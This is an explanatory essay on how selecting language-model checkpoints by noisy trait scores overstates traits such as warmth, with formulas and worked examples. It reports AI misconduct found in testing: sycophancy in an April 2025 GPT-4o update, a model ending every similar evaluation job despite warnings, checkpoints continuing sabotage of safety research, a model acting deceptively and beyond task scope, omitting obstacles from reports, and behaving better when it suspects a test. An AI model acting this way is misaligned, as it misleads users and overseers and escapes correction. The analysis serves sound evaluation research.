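# Selection Effects When Language Models Are Chosen by Personality and Trait Scores

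## How trait scores decide which model is released

A company that builds a large language model ends up with many versions of it, because it saves copies at different points in training and tries different data and settings. It chooses which one to release partly by character, which developers measure with tests that score each version on traits such as warmth, honesty or sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them when they are wrong). The version with the best score is usually not as good on that trait as the score indicates, because luck and faults in the test improve some scores, and choosing the best score favors the versions that benefited from them.

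OpenAI's release of an updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025 was a decision of this sort that went wrong in public. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed the update. Its engineers often test many small changes to the training process separately and then combine them into one updated model. That model goes through offline evaluations (fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat performance and personality), hands-on sessions with expert testers, and safety checks. Finally, OpenAI runs an A/B test, in which it gives the new model to a small number of users and looks at their ratings and usage.

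The April candidate's offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy that could have supported their concern. It relied on the positive signals and launched the model, finishing the rollout on Friday 25 April. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday night OpenAI was changing the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) to reduce this behaviour, and on Monday it began a full rollback to the earlier version.

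This was a failure of a gate, a rule that lets a version go forward only if its scores are good enough. The effect of selection can't be separated from the effect of training here, because OpenAI had also trained the update on user feedback. One new reward signal (a rating that reinforcement learning trains the model to increase) came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check. The A/B test also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that has learned to get thumbs-up will tend to do well in it, whether or not anyone compares it with other models.

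Afterwards, OpenAI made personality problems grounds for blocking a launch, along with hallucination, deception and reliability problems. It committed to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B results look good, and began adding sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and planned an optional "alpha" phase in which users could give feedback before launch. Because personality can now block a launch, trait scores and the errors in them have more influence on which models are released.

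### Candidates and trait scores

A checkpoint, or snapshot, is a copy of a model saved at one point in its training. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited set of partners. The model's *System Card* (2026), the report on testing that Anthropic published with it, mentions snapshots from various points in training and a "helpful only" variant without safeguards. A candidate is any checkpoint or variant that a developer compares with others for release or further training.

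A trait score is the number a test assigns to a candidate model for one trait. The simplest test is a questionnaire. The tester gives the model personality items like those psychologists use with people, asks it to rate its agreement with each from 1 to 5, and adds up the ratings. The score reflects how the model describes itself, which may not match how it behaves in conversation.

Judge ratings are based on behaviour, with a separate language model, the judge, reading the candidate's conversations and rating them for the trait. In Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, for example, each model goes through about 2,300 sessions in which an investigator model probes it in a simulated scenario. The scenarios come from a largely handwritten list of about 1,150 descriptions, and each goes to two investigators, one a version of Claude Opus 4.6 and the other Mythos Preview itself. An investigator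 can write the system prompt, play the user, invent tools and their results, and rewind a conversation to try a different approach. A judge then scores the target on several dozen dimensions. Many concern misconduct, but they also include sycophancy and character traits such as warmth, intellectual depth, humour and support for the user's autonomy. Warmth means a positive attitude to the user by default, including in disagreement where that is appropriate.

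Developers can also measure a trait from the model's internal activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes text. Researchers look for a pattern in the activations that goes with the trait and measure how strongly it appears. A judge can then use these readings. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how, for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review each audit transcript and a judge score the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect an internal state to a concrete choice by the model.

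### Threshold gates and best-of-N selection

Suppose that three checkpoints score 7.1, 7.4 and 7.6 for warmth on a ten-point scale. A threshold gate passes every candidate that scores above a fixed value. With a threshold of 7.3, the checkpoints with 7.4 and 7.6 both pass, and choosing between them requires another criterion. With a threshold of 8, none pass. Best-of-N selection takes the highest-scoring of N candidates, here the one with 7.6, even if all of them score poorly. Under best-of-N, a higher score always improves a candidate's chance of being selected, whereas under a gate it makes no difference once the candidate is above the threshold.

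A developer can easily combine the two rules, for example by discarding every candidate that fails on honesty and choosing the warmest of the rest. A developer can also test checkpoints one after another and stop at the first that passes. This is formally a gate, but the number of checkpoints tested matters much as N does in best-of-N selection.

In February 2026, Anthropic added a 24-hour testing window before its own staff could use Mythos Preview widely. It had previously allowed internal use as soon as a snapshot looked ready on the capability and safety evaluations run during training. During the window, it kept the first deployable version out of agentic internal tools such as Claude Code, where a model acts on real systems. A team from alignment, interpretability and security ran roughly a dozen assessments in parallel, including a scaled-up version of the behavioural audit, a replay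 of a week of real coding prompts from inside the company, and attempts to get the model to steal its own weights. Research leadership reviewed a single recommendation to proceed and lifted the restriction.

Anthropic later found that it had missed the most concerning behaviours during the one-day testing window and discovered them only by monitoring internal use. In one incident, a researcher asked an early version to end a single evaluation job, and it ended all similar jobs for every user despite specific warnings. Anthropic gives several reasons for missing these behaviours. The automated auditor struggles to simulate very long working sessions, and many of the worst behaviours are so rare that finding them takes a great many transcripts. Restricting access to a small group also reduced the variety of situations, and having only one day to test drew attention to blatant failures.

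On every assessment that isolates a model's inclinations, all the versions that Anthropic used appeared to pose less risk than Opus 4.6. The company attributes the added danger mainly to greater capability and the wider use that came with it. No statistical correction to the trait scores would have supplied the missing situations. Anthropic still considered the exercise worthwhile and said it would repeat it. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* has a section on a review process before internal deployment, which suggests that the practice has continued. Chief executive Dario Amodei has since proposed legally requiring companies to assess alignment risks before they train a new frontier model or deploy it internally, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

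OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). Rai reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) that, in internal tests, the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and tended to act beyond the authorised scope of a task.

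### What developers disclose about choosing between snapshots

These cases document gates, but there is much less evidence that developers rank sibling snapshots by trait scores and release the top one, because their published statements on method mostly concern when they test. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview continuously through post-training (the later stage, which shapes the model's behaviour) and ran the audit regularly during training, but it reports results for the final snapshot unless it notes otherwise. Similarly, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes safety evaluations throughout training but reports results from the deployed checkpoint. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* card adds that the company continually updates its models, so its figures for earlier models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those in previous cards. None of these statements gives the number of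 candidate snapshots, a comparison of their trait scores, or the rule for choosing which one to release.

In one of the few direct comparisons of checkpoints, external testers placed two unreleased checkpoints of Mythos Preview in the middle of tasks where the transcript already showed small acts of sabotage against safety research. The earlier checkpoint continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and the later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic presents these figures as findings about the model and does not link them to the choice of a checkpoint.

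The newest system cards compare a model with predecessors that are already public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, compares the model's harmlessness results with those of Opus 5. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the model received about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, compares two new models with GPT-6 Astra. According to a passage that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models performed similarly on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. These comparisons show whether a model improved on its predecessor, but not how it compared with the other candidates that were not released.

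An outside evaluator may test a different version of a model from the one released. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR, which evaluates AI models, received an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released one.

The most explicit account of a stopping rule comes from a forum exchange. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist inferred from the Claude 4 system card that Anthropic keeps training and testing until enough of its evaluations pass, then releases that checkpoint. If so, the released model could be a "lucky roll" that passed one set of tests but would often fail others like it. A co-author of Anthropic's alignment assessment replied that the real procedure was closer to continuing until the team felt reasonably confident that no remaining issue was severe enough to delay the launch. The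 team also shifted its attention away from evaluations that had already informed training. Another co-author did not think Anthropic had iterated very hard against the assessment. The exchange concerns one model from 2025, so it is weak evidence of what any company does in late 2026.

Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a developer also picks the best-scoring of several checkpoints. Some developers probably do, since keeping the checkpoint with the best evaluation result is ordinary practice in machine learning.

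### Score, trait and error

The argument needs a way to separate what a score measures from what else gets into it. Write the score as

$$\text{score} = T + B + E.$$

T is the true trait level, meaning how strongly the model shows the trait in the use that matters, expressed on the same scale as the score. E is random error, which changes when the same model takes the test again. In a behavioural audit, the investigator may try a different line of questioning, the target's replies may vary, and the judge may rate the same transcript differently. B is stable error, which is specific to one candidate and recurs at every retest. For example, a judge may mistake a prose style it likes for warmth. The scenarios may also miss the situations in which that candidate is cold, which is a risk when some scenarios are based on earlier models' failures. A model may also behave better when it recognises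 a test. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 suspected more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested.

Anthropic checked its audit for one possible consistent error, a judge's preference for its own model. It compared the results when Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview each served as both investigator and judge, and saw no sign of favouritism. This comparison would not reveal a bias that both judges share.

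The three invented checkpoints might break down as follows.

| Checkpoint | T | B | E | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.0 | 0.0 | +0.1 | 7.1 |
| Second | 7.3 | +0.2 | −0.1 | 7.4 |
| Third | 7.1 | +0.4 | +0.1 | 7.6 |

The developer sees only the last column, so best-of-N selection takes the third checkpoint, although the second is warmer. A retest would not reliably expose the mistake, because the third checkpoint would get a new E but keep its B, and would on average score 7.5 again.

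How far a developer can trust differences in that column depends on the test's reliability, r, the share of the variance in scores between candidates that is due to true differences. If the errors are independent of the trait and of each other, the variances add up, and

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T) + \mathrm{Var}(B) + \mathrm{Var}(E)}.$$

Under the same assumption, r equals the squared correlation between score and trait. The covariance of score and trait is Var(T), so the squared correlation is Var(T)² / (Var(T) × Var(score)), which simplifies to Var(T) / Var(score), or r.

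Suppose true warmth varies between candidates with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and B and E each have a standard deviation of 0.2. The variances are 0.09, 0.04 and 0.04, which gives r = 0.09/0.17, or about 0.53, so slightly under half of the variance in scores is error.

A developer who estimates reliability by testing every candidate twice and correlating the results will considerably overestimate it. B is the same in both rounds, so it raises the correlation, which is expected to be (0.09 + 0.04)/0.17, or about 0.76. Averaging over more rounds would shrink E but not B.

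## Why the best score overstates the trait

Even a test with no stable error overstates the trait of the top-scoring candidate, because luck has usually raised its score. Setting B to zero for every candidate isolates this effect and gives score = T + E.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this effect regressional Goodhart. Goodhart's law is the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The paper builds on an earlier discussion by Garrabrant and distinguishes four ways a measure and a goal can diverge when someone optimizes the measure. In the regressional case, anyone who selects on an imperfect measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal. The paper models the measure as the goal plus normal noise and admits only cases with measured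 values above a threshold. The model implies that the goal will be predictably smaller than the measure among the admitted cases. The paper does not calculate by how much, though the calculation takes only a few lines for normal distributions.

### The expected trait at a given score

Suppose that the trait levels of the candidates follow a normal distribution, that the errors follow a normal distribution around zero, and that a candidate's error has nothing to do with its trait level. Candidates are also independent of one another. Now write each candidate's trait as a part that moves with its score and a remainder R:

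$$T = \text{mean} + r\,(\text{score} - \text{mean}) + R.$$

Here "mean" is the average trait level over all candidates, which is also the average score, and r is the reliability. The equation is true by definition, because R is whatever is left over. What matters is that R turns out to be unrelated to the score. The covariance of R and the score is Cov(T, score) − r × Var(score). Both terms equal Var(T), as in the derivation of r as a squared correlation, so the covariance is zero. Trait and score are jointly normal, and for jointly normal quantities zero covariance means independence. So R averages zero at every score, high or low, which leaves

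$$\text{expected } T \text{ at score } s = \text{mean} + r\,(s - \text{mean}).$$

On average, a fraction of a candidate's lead over the mean equal to the score's reliability, r, is real, and the rest is luck. If r is 0.5, a checkpoint that scores six points above the mean probably has a true score about three points above it.

These steps don't require the error to change at a retest. A stable error B that was normal and independent of the trait would also add variance to the score, which would lower r and increase the discount.

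### The gap formula

Under best-of-N selection, the winner's expected score depends on how far the highest of N random draws tends to lie above the average. Let m(N) be the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Then

$$\text{winner's expected score} = \text{mean} + \mathrm{SD(score)} \times m(N).$$

The developer chose the winner by looking only at scores, and R is independent of the scores, so the choice does not shift R in either direction. The rule for the expected trait therefore applies to the winner as it does to anyone else:

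$$\text{winner's expected trait} = \text{mean} + r \times \mathrm{SD(score)} \times m(N).$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the expected selection gap:

$$\text{gap} = (1 - r) \times \mathrm{SD(score)} \times m(N).$$

To find m(N), note that the chance that all N draws lie below some value x is Φ(x) to the power N, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and φ its density. Differentiating gives the density of the maximum, and averaging x over that density gives a special case of an integral in Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*:

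$$m(N) = N \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,\varphi(x)\,dx.$$

It has no simple closed form for most N, but a computer evaluates it easily.

| N | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m(N) | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.25 | 2.51 |

The values rise quickly at first and then slowly. Going from 2 candidates to 10 adds almost one standard deviation, and going from 10 to 100 adds about the same again. A common approximation, the square root of 2 ln N, is too high at realistic sizes. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, note that it gives 1.67 for four candidates instead of the correct 1.03. Even at N = 100, it gives 3.03 instead of 2.51.

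Raising the number of candidates, N, increases the winner's true lead and the gap by the same factor, so the gap stays (1 − r)/r times the true lead whether the developer compares three checkpoints or three hundred. Only a more reliable test, with a higher r, makes the gap smaller relative to the true lead.

Hu and Tang derive the same formula for systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep the version that scores best. They note that the winner's true lead follows the breeder's equation from genetics, in which the next generation's improvement equals the parents' advantage multiplied by the trait's heritability. Here, reliability takes the place of heritability.

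They also tested the formula on data. Qwen models wrote several rewrites of an instruction in each generation, and the researchers scored every rewrite on 600 held-out questions. They used a small set of these questions to choose the best rewrite and a separate set to measure how good it really was. Across nine settings and selection sets of 8 to 256 questions, the share of the winner's lead that remained on the separate set differed by an average of 0.064 from the prediction that assumed normally distributed effects. Using the actual distribution reduced this difference to 0.034. With 16 selection questions, only 1 to 51% of the measured lead was real, depending on the setting. The scores measured accuracy rather than personality, and the formula's inputs came from the same data as the outcomes. The test therefore supports the form of the formula but gives little evidence of how well a developer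 could predict the gap in advance.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer scores checkpoints for warmth on a 100-point scale. The average checkpoint has a true level of 70, true levels have a standard deviation of 2, and the random error has a standard deviation of 3. The scores then have a variance of 4 + 9 = 13 and a standard deviation of about 3.61, and r is 4/13, or about 0.31.

With 20 candidates, the winner's expected score is 70 + 3.61 × 1.87, or 76.7. Its expected true level is 70 + 0.31 × 6.73, or 72.1. The table adds three variations: 100 candidates, 20 candidates with the error's standard deviation halved to 1.5, and a threshold gate at 75 instead of best-of-N. The gaps are calculated from unrounded figures.

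| Selection | Expected score | Expected true level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 20 | 76.7 | 72.1 | 4.7 |
| Best of 100 | 79.0 | 72.8 | 6.3 |
| Best of 20, error halved | 74.7 | 73.0 | 1.7 |
| All candidates above 75 | 76.6 | 72.0 | 4.6 |

Picking the checkpoint with the best of 20 scores gives an average true warmth of 72.1, compared with 70 for picking at random. Selection therefore helps, but the winning score overstates how warm the checkpoint is. The benefit also holds only on average, since a checkpoint that scores 76.7 still has about an 11% chance of being less warm than the average candidate.

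Testing 100 checkpoints instead of 20 raises the winner's score by 2.3 points but its true warmth by only 0.7. Halving the error raises true warmth more. If the errors of repeated tests are independent, a developer can halve the error by testing each checkpoint four times and averaging the results. Doing this for 20 checkpoints takes 80 tests and gives the winner an expected warmth of 73.0, compared with 72.8 from testing 100 checkpoints once each.

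The better-measured winner has the lower score, 74.7 against 79.0, but is slightly warmer on average than the other winner. Anyone who compared the scores without knowing how many candidates each winner was chosen from, or how noisy the tests were, would conclude that the higher-scoring model was much warmer.

The size of the error in the winning score depends on what the score is compared with. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which is about randomized experiments, sets out three definitions in use. The best estimate can be compared with the true value of the best option, the true value of the chosen option, or a fixed benchmark such as a control group. In the example, the warmest of 20 checkpoints has an expected true level of 73.7. The winning score is 3.0 points above that and 4.7 points above the chosen checkpoint's own true level. The 1.7-point difference is the warmth the developer lost by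 choosing the wrong checkpoint. The selection gap, as defined here, is the 4.7 points between the winning score and the chosen checkpoint's true level.

A developer will naturally compare a new model with the one already on the market. Suppose the developer retests the old model on the same test when the new one is ready. Nobody is choosing the old model based on this new score, so the score has no selection gap. The new model's score has the full 4.7-point gap, all of which counts towards the apparent improvement. If the old model's true level were 72, the announcement would show a gain of almost five points when the real gain was close to zero.

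### How unbiased scores produce a biased winner

Every score in the example is unbiased but the winning score is not, which can seem contradictory. A score is unbiased if repeated tests of the same checkpoint average out to its true level. A checkpoint with a true level of 72 will average 72 over many tests, and this holds for all 20 checkpoints, including the one that happens to win.

A developer who selects a checkpoint for its high score needs to know what sort of checkpoint tends to produce such a score. A score of 76.7 could come from a checkpoint that is truly at 76.7 and had average luck, or from one at 72 that gained 4.7 points by luck. Only about one checkpoint in 2,500 is truly at 76.7 or above, whereas luck adds 4.7 points or more in about one test in 17. Most checkpoints with such a score are therefore fairly ordinary ones that scored well by luck. Fresh tests of the winner would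 average 72.1, because the luck that helped it win does not carry over.

*Valuing Winners* derives the upward bias in the highest score from Jensen's inequality, which applies because the maximum is a convex function. The inequality implies that the average of the highest score is at least as large as the highest of the average scores. Suppose two checkpoints are both truly at 70, and each test is equally likely to come out 3 points too high or 3 points too low. In three of the four equally likely combinations, at least one checkpoint scores 73, and in the fourth both score 67. The higher score therefore averages 71.5, although each checkpoint averages 70.

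Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, examined this effect on public leaderboards, where each model's score is an unbiased estimate of its ability until the models are ranked by score. In their copy of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, which compares 173 models on 500 programming tasks, two models tied for first place with 79.2%. They estimate that selection accounts for 0.9 points of that score. Seven of the 13 increases in the leaderboard's top score in 2025 were smaller than this. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

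Xu and colleagues also note that keeping a benchmark private does not remove the effect, because it comes from the limited sample of tasks and would occur even if no developer had ever seen them. Similarly, a company that keeps a trait test out of its training data prevents a model from learning the test, but the model with the best score may still have scored well partly by luck.

The lowest scores in a ranking understate the trait. In the warmth example, the lowest of 20 scores averages 63.3, but the checkpoint that gets it has an expected true level of 67.9. A developer who looks at the spread between the top and bottom scores will think the checkpoints differ much more than they do.

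### The optimizer's curse

Decision theorists described the problem well before anyone applied it to language models. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that an analyst who estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed on average, even if each estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, which is therefore the expected disappointment. This equals m(3), because r is zero when the options are identical, and the gap formula reduces to the standard deviation of the error multiplied by m(N). With ten identical options, the expected disappointment is 1.54.

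Identical options are in a sense the worst case, because none is better than the others and only error separates the winner from the rest. Smith and Winkler also looked at three options whose true values are spaced Δ apart. The disappointment shrinks as the options move apart, since the best option wins more often and its estimate is unbiased. But the figures they first published for this were too low because of an error in their simulation, which a reader, Tim Nieman, pointed out. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives new figures.

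| Separation Δ, in SDs of the error | Disappointment, as first published | Corrected | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

Real differences between candidates do not eliminate the overestimate, which is why the correction matters. At a separation of one standard deviation, the analyst picks the right option 73% of the time but still overestimates its value by more than half a standard deviation. The uncorrected figures are still in circulation, and *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces the original table.

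Ben-Haim's notes also contain a short proof that needs no normal distribution, no equal errors and no independence between candidates. Let w be the candidate with the highest score and b the candidate with the highest true trait level. Then

$$\text{score}_w - T_w \;\ge\; \text{score}_w - T_b \;\ge\; \text{score}_b - T_b.$$

The first step holds because b has at least as much of the trait as w, and the second because w has at least as high a score as b. The identity of b does not depend on the test, so if its score is unbiased, the last expression averages zero, and the gap on the left must average at least zero. The proof gives the direction of the error under very weak assumptions, but finding its size requires assumptions about the distributions.

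The gap is smaller when candidates share errors. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equal options whose estimates are either high or low, like the two checkpoints above. If the two errors always coincide, both estimates are high half the time and low half the time, so the chosen option's estimate is right on average. Sibling checkpoints that face the same scenarios and the same judge probably share some of their error, and the formula for independent candidates would then overstate the gap. How much error they share has to be measured on real tests and checkpoints.

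A simulation in titotal's *The best cause will disappoint you* independently checks the formula. It compares 30 charitable programmes whose true effects have a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars, using estimates whose error has a standard deviation of 50. In ten thousand runs, the top estimate was typically too high by about 50 lives, or around 25% of the programme's actual effect. For these values, r = 0.8 and the formula gives an expected gap of 46 lives, which is 25% of the winner's expected effect. The top-ranked programme was actually the best one slightly more than half the time, and choosing it was still the right policy.

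That last conclusion depends on all the estimates being equally noisy. When titotal gave half of the programmes errors four times as large, one of the noisy programmes ranked first in 93% of runs, usually wrongly. Ignoring the noisy programmes and taking the best of the others saved nearly twice as many lives. Checkpoints tested on the same number of conversations will have roughly similar errors, but a checkpoint whose behaviour varies a lot between conversations has a noisier average than a consistent one. Ranking by raw score therefore favours the more variable checkpoint, even if its trait is no stronger.

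When the scores are equally noisy, picking the option with the best estimate is a sound decision, but the person who picks it will be too optimistic about the result. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes this point in a 2026 blog post that is also called *The optimizer's curse*. A developer can therefore be right to release the top-scoring checkpoint, even though publishing its score would tend to overstate the trait.

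### Threshold gates and the satisficer's curse

A developer who never ranks candidates runs into the same problem. In *The Satisficer's Curse*, Marks (2013) uses the title phrase for the overvaluation that occurs whenever someone accepts an uncertain option because its estimate exceeds a threshold. He regards it as more general than the optimizer's curse and the winner's curse, the tendency of the highest bidder in an auction to have overestimated the prize. Best-of-N selection has this structure, since the winner is the candidate that exceeded a threshold set by the runner-up's score.

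The derivation for best-of-N carries over with one change. If the threshold lies z standard deviations above the mean score, the candidates that pass have an average score of

$$\text{mean} + \mathrm{SD(score)} \times \frac{\varphi(z)}{1 - \Phi(z)},$$

and on average a fraction r of their lead is real, as before. In the warmth example a gate at 75 lies 1.39 standard deviations above the mean. About one checkpoint in twelve passes. The checkpoints that do average 76.6 on the test and about 72 in truth, so a gate that seems to guarantee a warmth of 75 lets through models that mostly fall short of it.

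A lenient gate leaves a smaller gap between test scores and true levels, but still leaves one. With a threshold of 65, most checkpoints pass, and they average 70.6 on the test against a true average of 70.2. A test with less error makes a fixed gate stricter, because fewer checkpoints pass by luck. If the developer halves the error and leaves the threshold at 75, only about one checkpoint in 44 passes, and those that pass have an average true level of 73.8.

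Selection can inflate a score even when there is only one candidate. Hu and Tang give the example of a single proposed change that is harmful by one standard deviation of the measurement error. Averaged over all possible tests, its score is correct. But if a developer adopts the change only when it appears to help, the measurements that lead to adoption overstate its effect by an average of 1.53 standard deviations. So a company that tests one model, and would have held it back after a poor result, can't take a passing score at face value either.

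When a developer tests checkpoints from the same distribution one after another and stops at the first that passes, allowing more attempts raises the chance that one will pass but not its expected warmth. A single checkpoint has about an 8% chance of passing the gate at 75, and at least one of 20 will pass about 82% of the time. In either case, the expected true warmth of the checkpoint that passes is about 72.

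### Whether this is Goodhart's law

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that this effect should not be called Goodhart's law, because it does not match either of the law's usual statements, which are that a measure ceases to be a good one when it becomes a target, and that a statistical regularity collapses under pressure. Suppose someone picks basketball players by height. The tallest candidate is probably not the best player, because height and skill are imperfectly correlated. But if taller people are better on average all the way up, then height is as good a guide among very tall people as it is among the rest. Height was an imperfect measure before anyone used it for selection, and it has not become worse. The post favors reserving the term for failures that go beyond the error expected from an imperfect correlation.

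Manheim and Garrabrant concede part of this in a footnote, where they say that their categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed, since none of the older terms had a formal definition. In a reply below the post, Manheim says that he admits or addresses the objections in much of his later work. In the paper, Manheim and Garrabrant defend the category as the simplest Goodhart effect and the most fundamental, because every inexact measure is subject to it.

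The warmth example mostly supports the objector. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimization, in the statistical relationship between goal and measure. In the example, one extra point of score goes with 0.31 extra points of expected warmth at both 60 and 79. The correlation between score and warmth does weaken, from 0.55 among all checkpoints to about 0.26 among those that pass the gate at 75. But that happens with any narrow range of scores, and the post mentions it only to exclude it.

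The dispute is only about terminology, though. Under either definition, a developer who reads 76.7 as the winner's warmth overestimates it by 4.7 points. "Regressional Goodhart" is still a useful label, as long as readers don't take it to mean that the test has stopped working or that choosing by it has backfired.

Researchers who accept the category disagree less than they seem to about how serious it is. Manheim and Garrabrant say that it cannot be avoided, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as apparently the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, with the advice to "just use Bayes". These claims are compatible because no rule for choosing among noisy scores can keep luck out of the choice, but someone who knows r and the mean can calculate how much luck to expect and discount the score accordingly. Developers have to estimate both numbers, so the discount is only as accurate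 as their estimates.

It also relies on the initial assumption that errors are normally distributed. Under that assumption, a higher score always means a higher expected trait, and searching more candidates always brings some improvement, however small. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of strong optimization depends critically on the tails of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. When large errors are common enough, optimizing the measure further can stop helping the goal or begin to harm it.

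## How noisy trait scores are and how many candidates really compete

For a given spread in true traits, the selection gap grows with the noise in the scores and with the number of candidates. Researchers have measured the noise in several kinds of trait test, but mostly on models or personas that probably differ from one another far more than checkpoints from one training run do. The number of candidates is harder to determine, because similar checkpoints may be equivalent to a smaller number of independent candidates, and developers may not report the checkpoints they discard.

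### Where the noise comes from

Averaging removes an error only if its cause changes from one score to the next. If a tester asks a model the same 50 questions ten times, the randomness in its answers averages out, but an unlucky choice of questions affects all ten scores.

| Source of noise | Do more items reduce it? | Do repeats on the same candidate reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of items | Yes | No |
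| Random decoding | Yes | Yes |
| Question order | Partly, if order affects items differently | Only with a new order each time |
| Wording | Yes, if the wording varies between items | Only with new wording each time |
| Conversation history | Not if all items share the same history | Only if the history changes |
| Judge model | Its random slips, but not its preferences | Its random slips, but not its preferences |
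| Training seed | No | No |

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger pool. A candidate's score on a question has two parts, the average x that it would get over many answers to that question and a random deviation with variance σ². For n independent questions,

$$\mathrm{Var(mean\ score)} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \text{average } \sigma^2}{n}.$$

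Asking more questions shrinks both parts of the variance, while sampling K answers to each question divides only the second part by K. In Miller's example, the questions are marked right or wrong and their difficulty is spread evenly, so Var(x) is 1/12 and the average σ² is 1/6. Sampling two answers per question instead of one then cuts the total variance by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half. Sampling more answers can never cut it by more than two thirds.

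If all candidates answer the same questions, part of this error cancels when the developer compares them, because a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the others. If two candidates' question scores have a correlation of 0.5 and there is no decoding noise, the variance of the difference between their average scores is half what it would be with separate question sets. Miller writes that the reduction is a third, but his formula gives a half. The remaining error comes from questions that happen to suit one candidate. It recurs at every retest that uses the same questions, so it belongs to the stable error B.

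During decoding, a model normally picks each word at random from a probability distribution, so identical runs can give different answers. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), GPT-5-mini answered survey questions in the role of many different personas, with three runs of each prompt. On average, differences between identical runs accounted for 17.5% of the variance in its answers, and 29.5% of the pairs of answers from such runs differed. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) reports less variation. Over 50 runs, the standard deviation averaged 2–4% of the mean score for five of six models and 7.7% for the sixth.

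Developers can reduce this randomness by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls it, but they may then measure behaviour that users never see. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025) gave six models a personality questionnaire at different temperatures and found that Neuroticism and Extraversion scores shifted. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In a true-or-false example, temperature zero rounds each answer's probability to 0 or 1, which triples Var(x), the part of the variance that repeats can't reduce. The provider's servers also add some randomness. Scale AI's *smoothing out llm variance* explains that other requests processed in the same batch can influence a model's output.

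### Order, wording and conversation history

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of question order, *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*. They gave models two standard questionnaires, the 44-item Big Five Inventory and the 27-item Short Dark Triad, in 250 random orders. The models rated one statement at a time from 1 to 5, with the earlier statements still in the conversation. The temperature was zero, so changes in a model's ratings came mainly from the order.

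Larger models were more consistent, but the paper reports standard deviations above 0.3 points even for models with over 400 billion parameters. Only one model in this part of the study, Llama 3.1 405B, was that large. The 0.3 is for single questions, and a Big Five trait score averages about nine of them. The trait score would have a standard deviation of about 0.1 if reordering moved the nine answers independently, and 0.3 if it moved them all together.

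Tosato and colleagues also wrote 100 paraphrases of each question. Paraphrasing added more variability than reordering in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, but made no significant difference in the 19 smaller ones. Keeping earlier questions in the conversation made the four large models more consistent and the small ones much less consistent. Step-by-step reasoning, tested at a temperature of 0.6, generally made answers more variable.

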